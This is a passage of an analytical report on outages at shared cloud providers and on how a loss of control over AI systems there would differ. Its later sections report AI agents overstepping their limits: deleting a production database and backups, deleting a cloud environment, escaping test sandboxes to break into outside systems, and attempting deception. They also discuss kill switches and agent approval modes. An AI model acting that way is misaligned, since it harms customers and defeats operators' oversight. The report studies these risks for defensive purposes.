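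| A whole cloud fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| A flaw in the model itself | Probably works | Fails | Probably works |

The same model on a second cloud is easier to use as a backup, because it should give similar answers to the same instructions. It would probably have worked in March if another cloud had sold GPT-5.2, since the mismatch was between settings and software on Azure. But every copy of a model has the same flaws. If a model gives dangerously wrong answers to some medical question, it will do so on both clouds. For a flaw of this kind β, the shared fraction of failures, is close to 1. (Harmful behaviour is a different problem from an outage, because the service appears to be working.)

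A different model may not have the same flaw, though two models trained on similar data could well share some. Using a second model also takes more work, because the company has to test its instructions on both and keep testing as the models change, and some tasks may work well on only one. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*, reports that Bedrock has more than a hundred models. This gives customers many alternatives if one model fails, but none would help a customer who could not reach Bedrock.

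Some companies already switch between models. Gong, whose software analyses sales calls, used other models where it could when Gemini failed on 27 February, according to IsDown's *We currently experiencing issues with our Google integration* (2026). Some of its features still failed or were unreliable for about two hours. In June, Google mistakenly applied a usage limit to LiveKit, which provides tools for building voice assistants. Some Gemini requests failed but other companies' models were unaffected, according to LiveKit's *Intermittent errors for Google Gemini models via Inference* (2026). A second Google region might not have helped, because the limit applied to LiveKit's whole account.

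Switching to another AI service works best when few companies do it at once. If one service fails and many of its users move to another, they may overwhelm it, much as redirected traffic overwhelmed Microsoft 365's gateways in November 2026. A company that has reserved capacity on the second service is more likely to have its requests served.

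## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases cover ten separate failures, because Azure's network failed three times and Azure OpenAI twice. The table draws mostly on the providers' own reports, including those of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Times run from the start of each disruption.

| Failure | Trigger | Boundary that failed | What kept running | Cause found | Service restored | What ended it |
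|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, October 2026 | Cable fault; generators did not start | Between zones, in part | Most work in the other two zones | Minutes | 6 h 8 min | Standby power, then disk recovery |
| Gulf, March 2026 | Drone strikes | Between zones, and between neighbouring regions | Servers in the third UAE zone, at first | At once | Never, for some data | Customers moved away |
| Virginia, October 2025 | Two programs collided and emptied an address record | Between services in the region | Servers already on | 50 min | 14 h 32 min | Manual correction, then limits on incoming work |
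| Google, June 2025 | Policy with blank fields | Between regions | Servers already on | 10 min | 3 h 4 min | Emergency switch, then slow restarts |
| Front Door, October 2025 | Faulty settings | Between rollout stages | Customers' own servers, though visitors could not reach them | At most 1 h 29 min | 8 h 24 min | Corrected settings |
| West US, July 2026 | Repair list named every device | Between two network paths | Work inside the region | About 3 h | 4 h 57 min | Reversing the change |
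| Gateways, September 2026 | Mass restarts and a slow control plane | Between redundant copies, in 33 regions | Most existing connections | 3 h 25 min | 5 h 45 min | Reversing an earlier change |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Heavy load on a hidden defect | Between groups of servers | Teams, mostly | Under 15 h | 23 h 50 min | New update, installed group by group |
| GPT-5.2, March 2026 | Settings the engines did not support | Between rollout stages | Other GPT models | At most 3 h 58 min | 20 h 12 min | Earlier settings and full routing data |
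| Sweden Central, September 2026 | Update emptied a cache | Between models in one region | Other regions | 6 h 27 min | 5 h 55 min | Changing a health check |

### Finding the cause and restoring service

At Google in June 2025 and at AWS in Virginia, engineers knew the cause when only 5% or 6% of the outage had passed. In London and the Gulf, the cause was physical and fairly obvious. Engineers spent most of the outage time clearing queues, checking disks and restarting programs slowly enough not to overload anything.

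A power failure in Azure's West US region on 7 February 2026 followed the same pattern. According to Microsoft, generators were powering all the equipment after about three and a half hours, but the last services took more than 20 hours to recover. Many storage machines could not finish starting because files they needed to download arrived late or not at all.

Three of the ten failures don't fit the pattern because their causes were hard to find. Finding the cause took about 60% of the outage both in West US in July and at the gateways in September, and in Sweden Central engineers found the original trigger only after service was back. The triggers were a repair that had not properly begun, an earlier software change and an update to a different service, all of which were hard to connect with the symptoms. AWS's engineers could find the cause more easily because the address record was visibly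 empty.

Customers often lost the ability to make changes while their existing services kept running, as in Virginia and, to some extent, at Google. BTW Media points out that Google's failure impaired the functions customers needed to inspect, scale and recover their services. Servers that keep running are still at risk if their owners can't repair them.

The Front Door, Microsoft 365 and Azure OpenAI cases were different because the parts that failed handled users' requests. AI services may be especially exposed to such failures, because each question to a hosted model needs an account check, a route and an available engine.

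Automatic recovery made several of these failures worse. It filled the surviving zones in London, removed healthy machines in Virginia, overloaded working servers at Microsoft 365 and kept restarting healthy programs in Sweden Central. Microsoft describes two more examples from 2026. In Azure's East US region in April, failover to a spare copy did not complete, and the trouble later moved from zone to zone until it had reached all three. On 29 May, after engineers had largely restored Azure OpenAI from another failure, a surge of retries from one of Microsoft's own services overloaded it again.

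These cases do not show that automatic failover does more harm than good, because successful failovers barely affect customers and are rarely reported. The gateways in September are a rare documented example of failover working during a larger failure.

### An empty value taken as valid

The failures at AWS in Virginia and at Google both involved an empty value, as did one at Cloudflare on 20 February 2026. The Cloudflare failure began with a job for removing customers' internet addresses (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

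Some organisations own blocks of addresses and have Cloudflare announce them, which tells other networks to send traffic for those addresses to Cloudflare. If Cloudflare withdraws the announcement, visitors can't get through, even if the customer's machines are working. Customers regularly ask Cloudflare to stop announcing some of their blocks. Staff used to handle these requests by hand, and the new job was supposed to automate this.

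The job queried a database for the blocks marked "pending delete", but sent that label with no value. The database's software ignored the empty label and returned every block. The job treated the result as a list of blocks to delete and began deleting them.

The job started at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped it at 18:46, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. At that speed, withdrawing all of them would have taken over three hours, so about three-quarters of the blocks survived because the job was slow and someone noticed it. If the job had withdrawn every block in one step, stopping it 50 minutes later would not have saved any of them.

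Restoring the blocks took until 23:03, or 5 hours 7 minutes by the published timeline. Tuber and Trumic give 6 hours 7 minutes, perhaps because of an arithmetic error. Many customers could re-announce their blocks themselves from 19:19, but for about 300 blocks the job had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products. Laravel (2026), which hosts web applications, tried to restore its blocks at about 19:40 and found the option unavailable. Its service was down for about three and a quarter hours.

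Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that the change behind the outage was meant to improve reliability. It was part of "Code Orange: Fail Small", a Cloudflare programme to replace risky manual work with safer automation. A fix also introduced the Microsoft 365 defect, and the settings that broke GPT-5.2 were partly intended to make it more resilient. These cases suggest that engineers need to test safety improvements as rigorously as any other change. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take, but not a job that deletes data on its own.

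Missing data caused a different failure in each system. DNS returned AWS's empty record as a valid answer, Google's program crashed on blank fields, and Cloudflare's software read the missing value as "all". AWS could have prevented its failure by refusing to publish an address record without addresses, and Google could have prevented its own by checking the policy for blank fields before copying it.

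Cloudflare's best protection would have been a limit on how much one job can delete without a person's approval, and the company is building something similar. Such a limit is more useful than a check for empty values because it also works when the mistake has another cause. For example, it might have stopped the West US repair, where the list of devices was far too long but not empty.

### Contained faults and base rates

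All ten failures spread or caused serious disruption, which is why detailed accounts of them exist. AWS publishes summaries only of failures with a broad impact, and lists just 18 since 2011. Hicks and Collins counted 1,290 network outages worldwide in March 2026 alone. Their count includes internet providers and other companies' networks, so the 18 can't be treated as a share of it, but it suggests that many faults never become widely known.

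The Dutch cooling failure in July 2026 lasted slightly longer than the Virginia outage, but Google Cloud counted only 20 affected customers of one product and nine of another, and gave no number for the third. Choosing cases for their wide reach would exclude this one and make the boundaries between zones look weaker than they are.

The selection also omits some failures that crossed boundaries. On 29 May 2026, lightning cut the grid supply to all three zones of Azure's West US 2 region. The generators worked, but parts of the cooling system shut down and stayed locked off, and at least one data centre in every zone overheated. Microsoft called this a "systemic failure" of the cooling infrastructure. Each zone had its own cooling, but the equipment evidently shared a weakness.

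Outages are hard to count. IsDown's *Microsoft Azure Outage History* lists 46 Azure outages in 12 months, while StatusGator's *Azure Outage History* lists 23 since January 2025. Both companies sell monitoring, and neither count is a good estimate of how often a particular customer lost service.

Academic studies are older but give somewhat better base rates. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi et al., 2016) covers 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. It concludes that spare copies are not enough, because detection, failover and the backup itself all have to work. But it relies on news stories and public reports, which also favour large failures.

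Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, avoided part of this problem by using Microsoft's internal records of 152 severe incidents in Teams. Bugs in code or settings caused about 40% of them, and infrastructure, deployment and dependencies caused the rest. Engineers ended nearly 80% of the incidents without first correcting the code or settings, for example by undoing a change or moving traffic. This fairly closely matches the last column of the table.

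The 2021 study of reported cloud failures is the most useful source here for judging how widely failures spread. It found that 11% to 45% of each large provider's reported failures spanned several regions, compared with six of the ten in the table. The table therefore shows how failures can spread but is a poor guide to how often they do.

### What the AWS outage cost

Two companies published estimates of the losses from the October 2025 AWS outage within about ten days. Parametrix put US companies' losses at $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). Parametrix based its estimate on its own monitoring, which showed a severe phase of 2 hours 36 minutes that affected most customers in the region, followed by seven and a half hours of patchier disruption.

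CyberCube (2025) made a narrower estimate, covering only the losses that insurers would have to pay worldwide. Its range was $38 million to $581 million, with most outcomes near the bottom. Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) gives about $40 million as the likely figure. CyberCube produced the estimate with its commercial risk model, which put the number of affected organisations at nearly 70,000, including more than 2,000 large ones, according to Asia Insurance Post's *Insurance loss estimated for outage at AWS* (2025). CyberCube calculated likely claims three days after the outage, rather than counting actual ones.

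The two estimates are compatible. If US companies lost $500 million and insurers worldwide pay $40 million, insurance covers less than a tenth of the damage. That is plausible, since many companies have no insurance for outages and policies often start paying only after an outage has lasted several hours. Zywave (2025) cites a Moody's analysis of more than 570 service providers, 38% of which were running again within five hours.

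Much larger estimates call for more caution. Two days after the outage, Parametrix told Artemis that the disruption might have caused billions in lost opportunity and downtime worldwide. Haranas cites a New Relic survey that puts the average cost of a high-impact outage at $1.85 million an hour. Multiplying that by 2,000 large organisations and 2.6 hours gives $9.6 billion, at least 15 times Parametrix's estimate for the United States. But the survey average is for outages that badly hurt a company, so it is a mistake to apply it to every company that had some trouble that morning.

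Parametrix sells monitoring and outage insurance, CyberCube sells risk models to insurers, and New Relic sells monitoring software, so all three benefit from fear of outages. But insurers also want investors to believe that they can afford the claims, which may favour describing the event as moderate. These interests don't make the estimates wrong, but I would trust an audited total of paid claims more, and no such total is public.

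### Whether concentration does net harm

Cloud providers may well be more reliable than the server rooms they replaced. They employ specialists, keep spare equipment and can repair a fault once for all their customers. Little public data exists to test this, because companies rarely publish reports when their own servers fail.

The earlier example of 100 firms on one system can show how much more reliable the cloud must be to make up for failures that coincide. AWS's Virginia region has an estimated availability of 99.95%, or about 4.4 hours of downtime a year. If damage grows in proportion to the number of firms down, moving there reduces harm whenever the firms' old systems were down for longer than that.

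The answer changes if damage grows with the square of the number of firms down. With 100 independent systems, each down for a fraction q of the time, average damage is 100q + 9,900q². If all 100 firms share a region that is down for 0.0005 of the time, average damage is 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5. Moving to the shared region therefore reduces average damage only if q is above about 0.018, which means each old system was down for more than about 158 hours (six and a half days) a year, and few banks would tolerate that much downtime.

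The 2025 outage gives only limited evidence of how damage grows. Parametrix told Artemis that the event was too small to count as a catastrophe, which suggests that losses did not multiply dramatically as more firms failed. But the most severe phase came at night in the United States, and the same fault at midday, or one lasting three days, might have been much worse in ways that a few hours of lost sales don't show.

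Firms that leave the cloud can still fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, many of them in companies' own offices and data centres. According to a report listed by Actuarial Review, Parametrix estimated the insured losses at $540 million to $1.08 billion, well above CyberCube's likely figure for AWS. The comparison with 100 separate systems understates the risk of shared failure in in-house computing if all 100 install the same update.

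It is unclear whether concentration reduces the harm from ordinary faults by more than it increases the harm from rare, very large ones. A few years without a very large failure would not settle the question, because most of the possible harm lies in events that have not happened yet.

### Several zones, regions or clouds

London was the only one of the ten failures in which copies in several zones would have been enough for most customers. A copy in a distant region would also have helped in the Gulf, Virginia, West US and Sweden Central failures, and in the GPT-5.2 failure if that region was unaffected. Customers needed a second provider to withstand Google's June failure and the Front Door and Microsoft 365 failures.

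This makes availability zones look less effective than they are, because a failure that stays within one zone seldom becomes a case. Zones are also the cheapest protection, but some regions don't have them. Azure's West US region has none, so Microsoft recommends using several regions.

A second cloud is a much larger commitment, because the customer has to copy data between providers, maintain two sets of permissions, train staff on both and rehearse the switch. Actuarial Review nevertheless encourages actuaries to help their employers spread work over several clouds. Whether this makes sense depends mainly on what an hour of downtime costs. With 4.4 hours of downtime a year, a shop that loses $1,000 an hour should spend no more than about $4,400 a year to avoid all of it. A company that loses New Relic's average of $1.85 million an hour could justify spending about $8 million a year.

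Even then, the switch may depend on a shared supplier. Less than two weeks before the worldwide Front Door failure, Redmondmag (2025) pointed out that customers can't set up a second Front Door as a backup, because it is a single global service. Microsoft advised using Traffic Manager, another Azure product, to send visitors directly to the customer's own servers. This bypasses Front Door, including the filtering it provides, but still depends on Microsoft.

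Microsoft also describes a manual "break-glass" procedure for redirecting visitors. A person is slower than a program, but less likely to switch thousands of users back and forth because of a faulty health check. For a small company that can tolerate half an hour offline, a rehearsed manual switch is probably better than an automatic one.

### When separately written programs fail together

Advocates of a second cloud assume that systems built by different people will fail at different times. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption in 1986. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately but from the same specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million test inputs.

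The versions were individually reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Eckhardt and Lee had given a mathematical explanation the year before, based on some inputs being harder than others for everyone. Suppose two programs are written independently and each fails on 1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, both fail on 0.01%. But if the failures all fall within the hardest 2% of inputs, and each program fails on half of those, both fail on 0.5%, which is 50 times as often.

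Algirdas Avižienis had pioneered the use of several program versions. He and his colleagues objected that the experiment's development process was not rigorous enough. Better specifications and testing might have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether the failures were independent and had never claimed that several versions were useless.

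Their data support that more modest position. The average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. From the published counts, two versions chosen at random would both fail on about 13 in a million, compared with 0.4 if they were independent. So independence was wrong by a factor of more than 30, but a second version still covered about 98% of the first one's failures. In the beta-factor model, β would be roughly 0.02. (This is a figure for small student programs and says nothing precise about clouds.)

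Large providers seem to find the same things hard. AWS's lease system and Google's Service Control were built by different engineers, but both struggled when thousands of machines or programs came back at once. They failed four months apart because nothing triggered both weaknesses on the same day. Knight and Leveson gave every program the same input, whereas two clouds usually face different ones. A customer with a copy on each cloud should worry most about events that reach both together, such as a flaw in software that both use, an attack on both, or a rush of customers from one cloud to the other after a failure.

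## How an AI problem inside a shared cloud would differ from an outage

Apart from the drone strikes in the Gulf, every failure described so far began with a fault that had no aim. AI systems now answer customers' questions, write software and help to run the clouds themselves, so a problem could also begin with something an AI system does. It might start in a widely used model, in an AI agent with permission to change cloud systems, or in an AI system that a provider uses in its own operations. (An agent is an AI model that can use tools and carry out many steps without a person directing each one.)

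### What has happened and what is hypothetical

A model with millions of users could start behaving harmfully toward all of them at once. A mild case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it so agreeable that it encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The fault caused no outage, so a monitor that only counted failed requests would have missed it. A severe version, in which a shared model sabotages its users' software or gives most of them dangerous advice, is still hypothetical.

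Agents with permission to change cloud systems have already made damaging changes, though the known cases are small.

No AI system is confirmed to have acted against its operators' intentions while helping to run AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. The closest evidence comes from tests of new models. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. Meta reported a similar breach in August, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an Anthropic model had tried to deceive a software developer.

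These incidents show that models can exceed the limits their developers set and affect outsiders. But at least some of the models were taking cybersecurity tests that require breaking into systems, so the incidents probably overstate how often a model would do this in routine work. TechTarget also notes that in several cases the model was pursuing its assigned task through an opening left by mistake. Careful engineers would leave fewer such openings in a provider's operations, but a model working there would start with much more access.

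### The dispute over Kiro

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, was down for about 13 hours in one region in mainland China. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*.

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). The engineer did not need a second person's approval for the change, which Amazon would normally require.

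Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. Kiro normally requests authorisation before it acts, but Amazon told the newspaper that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

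Both accounts can be true, because the permissions made the change possible and Kiro chose to make it. Amazon has not described what Kiro did or why, so outsiders can't judge whether an engineer with the same permissions would have made the same mistake. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution under either account.

Employees also described a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. It had earlier told the Financial Times that this incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so something may have gone wrong in an internal system.

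A similar dispute followed outages in Amazon's online shop in March 2026. Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Amazon had found a "trend of incidents", with AI-assisted changes among the factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that AWS was not involved.

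### PocketOS and the November patches

A case from April 2026 is better documented, because the customer described it publicly and the cloud provider acted on it. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with one request to Railway, the cloud provider that stored them. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misinterpreted a routine task.

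Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway also extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before a deletion becomes permanent. The agent's mistake and Railway's design both contributed to the damage. A hurried employee could have sent the same request, but would probably have taken longer than nine seconds to decide, leaving more time to reconsider.

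AI's role in a failure can be much harder to establish. In November 2026, several American banks, the air traffic system and Microsoft 365 had outages within about a week. *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested AI could be responsible. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) gives a narrower explanation for some of the outages. AI models now find security flaws so quickly that companies are rushing out repairs, and some of the repairs break things. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model.

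A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked faulty patches to the bank outages and to the failure of a communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA). *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine incidents from that period and finds explicit reports of patching work only for the NSA failure. Even there, AI's known role was finding flaws, which is different from an agent damaging a system by itself.

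Agents do not yet seem to be a major cause of large cloud outages. Haranas attributes the biggest ones of 2026 mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Agents may cause more small failures than are publicly known, since Amazon described the Cost Explorer disruption only after a newspaper reported it.

### How far agents may act in each cloud

Google lets an AI agent called AI Operator respond first to incidents in its own systems. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report in *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running) that the agent has run on thousands of incidents. AI Operator repairs minor incidents by itself, but an engineer has to approve critical operations. A separate program tests each proposed change before making it, for example by checking whether the remaining machines have enough capacity, and sends the request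 to a person if the risk looks too high.

Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) says that more than 3,000 of the company's internal services use the agent, and that it has processed over 1.5 million incidents and resolved "up to 50%" of them without a person. "Up to" suggests that the true share is lower. Microsoft doesn't say how serious the incidents were, and many may have been minor alarms.

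Azure customers can use the same agent, and Microsoft says it can do anything a person can do with Azure's command-line tool, subject to its permissions. In "review" mode it asks before changing Azure resources, and in "autonomous" mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends review mode for incidents in live systems, but new incident response plans default to autonomous mode. A customer who accepts that default may let the agent restart live servers without approval.

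AWS is more cautious with the agent it sells to customers. AWS says its Ops Agent proposes an exact action and the steps for undoing it, then does nothing until a person approves. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent cannot create or change resources by default. The team that runs Kiro's servers also uses an agent to diagnose faults, but gives it read-only access to AWS accounts. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call only had to read it and decide what to do.

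That is a real saving, but it makes the engineer's approval depend heavily on the agent's account of the problem. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that a person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Papapanagiotou and colleagues similarly worry that people who must review several times as much code when AI writes it get tired and start to approve it without proper scrutiny.

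Agents can also connect clouds that customers have kept separate. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* blog announced in 2026 that the agent could investigate problems in AWS and Google Cloud too. Its access to Google Cloud starts as read-only, but customers can allow changes. If a bank keeps a backup on a second cloud and lets one agent change both copies, β, the shared fraction of failures, rises because one mistaken instruction could damage both copies, even though the clouds still have separate power, staff and software.

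In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) compares an agent that responds to incidents with automation that controls a system, and considers agents the most complex software people have built. Much simpler automation has already worsened several outages by removing healthy servers or restarting programs that were only waiting. An agent may avoid those mistakes because it can consider more evidence, but engineers will find the mistakes it does make harder to predict.

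### What an outage implies about control

The case for treating outages as evidence about AI risk starts from the premise that a control plane that can break every customer's systems can also change them. If so, anything that gained control of it could harm every customer that an outage could reach.

Stopping a system takes less control over it than changing it does, so a component that can cause an outage cannot always alter customers' data. In London, a controller that failed to start the generators stopped most of a zone, but it could not have altered customers' files. Someone who controlled Service Control, Google's program for checking requests, might refuse valid requests or admit improper ones, but could not by that alone rewrite a customer's database. Systems that create servers and grant permissions have much broader powers, so someone who controlled them could probably change customers'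 systems as well as stop them.

A map of who depends on which control systems also shows where harm could reach. If 10,000 companies rely on one permissions system, they all have a reason to ask who and what can change it. A list of past outages is a poor substitute for this map because it omits permissions systems that have never failed, and one of those could be among the most dangerous to lose control of.

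To make a change, an AI agent needs either permission or a failure in the controls that should stop it. The AWS and Google outages don't show that an AI system could get that access. The race condition at AWS needed no permission to empty the address record, and the policy with blank fields spread through Google because the company's database was built to copy it. A provider that is careless about how fast it copies policies may still strictly limit who can write them.

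An outage that stops 10,000 customers is evidence of how many customers a failure can reach, but it provides almost no evidence about the chance that an AI system gains access, misuses it and goes unstopped. The risk depends heavily on that chance. For an AI problem in a control system that would harm 10,000 customers, a one-in-a-million chance each year means an expected 0.01 customers harmed a year, while a one-in-a-hundred chance means 100.

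Evidence about access has to come from other sources, such as tests of models, records of agents' permissions and reports of their actions. The test incidents of 2026 are a reason not to assume that the chance is negligible, but they can't be used to estimate it because none involved a hyperscale provider's control plane.

### Loss of service and loss of control

Even an AI problem that reached the same customers as an outage could unfold very differently.

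| | Loss of service | Loss of control over an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Users usually notice within minutes | Services may keep working normally |
| Duration | Usually hours | Possibly months if nobody notices |
| Reaction to the response | A fault has no aim, though load may rise | The system may try something else |
| Restoring an earlier state | Often enough, if that state is sound | May leave some of the harm in place |

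The most important difference is probably that an AI problem can go unnoticed for longer. People who can't pay or open their email complain at once, but one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed went undetected for months. The defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage also went unnoticed, from July to November 2026, but it did little or no known harm until the servers froze. An AI system could do harm for as long as it went unnoticed. In the PocketOS case, though, an agent's mistake was as obvious as any outage.

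The durations of past outages are a poor guide to how long an AI problem would last. Most of those outages lasted between three and 24 hours because engineers started work soon after the trouble began. Too few cases of lost control over AI systems are known to give a typical duration, and those discovered quickly are the most likely to be counted.

Ordinary faults can grow worse while engineers work on them, as happened when retries overloaded AWS's lease system. An AI agent, unlike a queue of retries, might also look for a new route when someone blocks it, because persistence is part of what makes it useful. If AI Operator's first repair fails, it investigates again and plans a different one. Engineers want this when its diagnosis is right, but if it has misunderstood the problem, each new attempt may do more damage. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer interviewed by TechTarget, warns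 of agents that compound one wrong decision with further actions. An agent working against its operators' intentions would be even harder to deal with, since it might treat their repairs as another obstacle. The drone strikes are the only one of the seven cases in which the cause could respond to the defence, and AWS's usual advice to move to the next zone soon failed there.

Restoring an earlier state worked for PocketOS because the agent had made one destructive change and Railway could recover the data. It would not have been enough if the agent had also sent customers' records to outsiders, since a backup cannot make leaked records private again. Reverting to an earlier version of a model helps only if that version lacks the harmful behaviour. OpenAI could go back to the previous GPT-4o because the problem came with the latest update. If a harmful tendency had arisen early in training,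 every stored version might have it, much as Azure Front Door's "last known good" settings contained the fault that engineers were trying to remove.

Restoring an earlier version may also become harder for ordinary reasons. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when AI writes code quickly, dozens of other changes may follow a faulty one before anyone notices the fault. Going back would undo all of them, including security fixes. Google therefore wants more switches that turn off one piece of code, and AI that can write a targeted correction. The second remedy relies on AI to repair problems that AI may have caused, so it is safer when the problem is an ordinary bug than when the model's intentions are in doubt.

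### Fewer places to watch and to switch off

Concentration also makes a faulty model easier to withdraw. A provider that runs a model for all its customers can withdraw it itself, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. If 10,000 companies had each kept a copy on their own machines, OpenAI could only have asked them to stop using it, and some would not have received or followed the request.

Google has built a similar control for the agents that operate its systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a "red button" that lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw all agents' permission to act without approval. It works because agents must send their changes through one central system, where Google can also record and check them. Google gives no example of engineers using this button in an emergency, though a similar one helped end its June 2025 outage.

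A central provider can also notice rare behaviour sooner. Suppose a model does something harmful in one request out of a million. A company that sends 10,000 requests a day would see it about once every 100 days, and might dismiss it as a one-off. A provider serving 10,000 such companies handles 100 million requests a day, so it would see about 100 cases a day. But it would have to recognise them, and Microsoft was slow to do so when GPT-5.2's errors on Azure looked like customers' mistakes. Harmful answers that produce no error would be harder to find, and customers' privacy limits how closely a provider can read their requests.

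If the provider's monitor misses a type of harm, it misses it for every customer. If 10,000 companies each checked in their own way, one might catch it, but that company would then have to persuade the provider to act. Many independent observers are probably better at discovering an unfamiliar problem, though a central operator is better at stopping it once it has been found.

An off switch for AI agents has to keep working during the problem it is meant to stop. Azure's automatic recovery in West US and Cloudflare's emergency override both failed because they depended on the systems that had broken, and neither failure involved an adversary. An off switch that shares a login system or network with the agents it controls could also fail by accident when engineers need it.

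Switching off a model that millions of people rely on causes an outage for all of them. The people deciding may have only a few suspicious examples to go on, and a false alarm could stop thousands of businesses for nothing. This gives them a reason to wait for better evidence, and the reason grows stronger as more organisations depend on the model. Each customer that can manage without the model for a day makes the decision to switch it off a little easier.

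## What the record implies for isolation and recovery

To contain a problem in a shared cloud, people must notice it, decide what to do, stop further changes, isolate the affected part, keep essential services running and then restore the rest. Outages give engineers practice at all of this, although an AI system that had escaped control could be harder to detect and might react to their efforts. Azure's outage of 2–3 February 2026 is a useful case because an automated security measure started it and the repair caused a second failure.

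### A security policy that closed the wrong accounts

Some cloud storage accounts let anyone read their files without logging in. This anonymous access can expose data by mistake, so Microsoft runs a recurring job that turns it off on the company's own accounts unless they need it. On 2 February the job ran with faulty data about which accounts to change, and it turned off anonymous access on some that hold extensions, small programs that a new virtual server downloads to configure and secure itself.

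New servers could no longer fetch their extensions, so customers in many regions had trouble creating servers or adding to the ones they had. GitHub Actions, which runs automated tests for programmers, had trouble in every region because its jobs timed out waiting for machines. GitHub's AI coding agent uses the same machines and had trouble too.

According to Microsoft, a defect in the health assessment let the faulty data spread quickly despite the job's staged release.

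| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February, 18:03 | The job starts |
| 18:29 | Monitoring detects failures in some regions |
| 19:46 | The failures in several regions appear related |
| 20:10 | Engineers start working together on a remedy |
| 21:18 | They identify the job and switch it off |
| 21:50 | They begin reopening accounts in all affected regions |
| 3 February, 00:08 | An identity service in the East US region starts to fail |
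| 00:30 | All the accounts are open again |
| 03:55 | Engineers begin removing all traffic from the identity service |
| 04:25 | They begin letting traffic back |
| 06:05 | Service is back to normal |

The second failure began because work that had been waiting for hours resumed all at once. Much of it needed managed identities, a service that lets a program prove its identity to other Azure services without storing a password. The service in East US could not keep up, and programs that got no answer retried. Automatic routing then sent some of the retries to West US and overloaded the service there too, much as failover later spread the Microsoft 365 failure.

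If three programs in a chain each try a failed request three times, one customer's request can become 27 by the end. Engineers twice added capacity to the identity service, but the retries more than filled it. The service worked again only after they removed all its traffic, let the machines recover and gradually readmitted requests. That took 2 hours 10 minutes, after more than three and a half hours of trying other remedies.

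The disruption lasted 12 hours, and the second failure caused almost half of that. Microsoft told customers they could have done nothing to avoid the disruption.

### Noticing and deciding

Microsoft's monitoring detected the February failure within 26 minutes, but engineers needed almost three more hours to find the job that caused it. A list of every recent automated change might have led them to it sooner. It would have to include jobs that nobody had started that day and changes to services other than the one with the symptoms. The Sweden Central failure in September supports including other services, because engineers checked recent changes to Azure OpenAI when the cause was an update to a different service.

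A harmful AI model might not cause any requests to fail, so its provider would depend more on people, including outsiders, who examine what the model does. In June 2026, for example, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards of an Anthropic model. Anthropic has since promised to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock.

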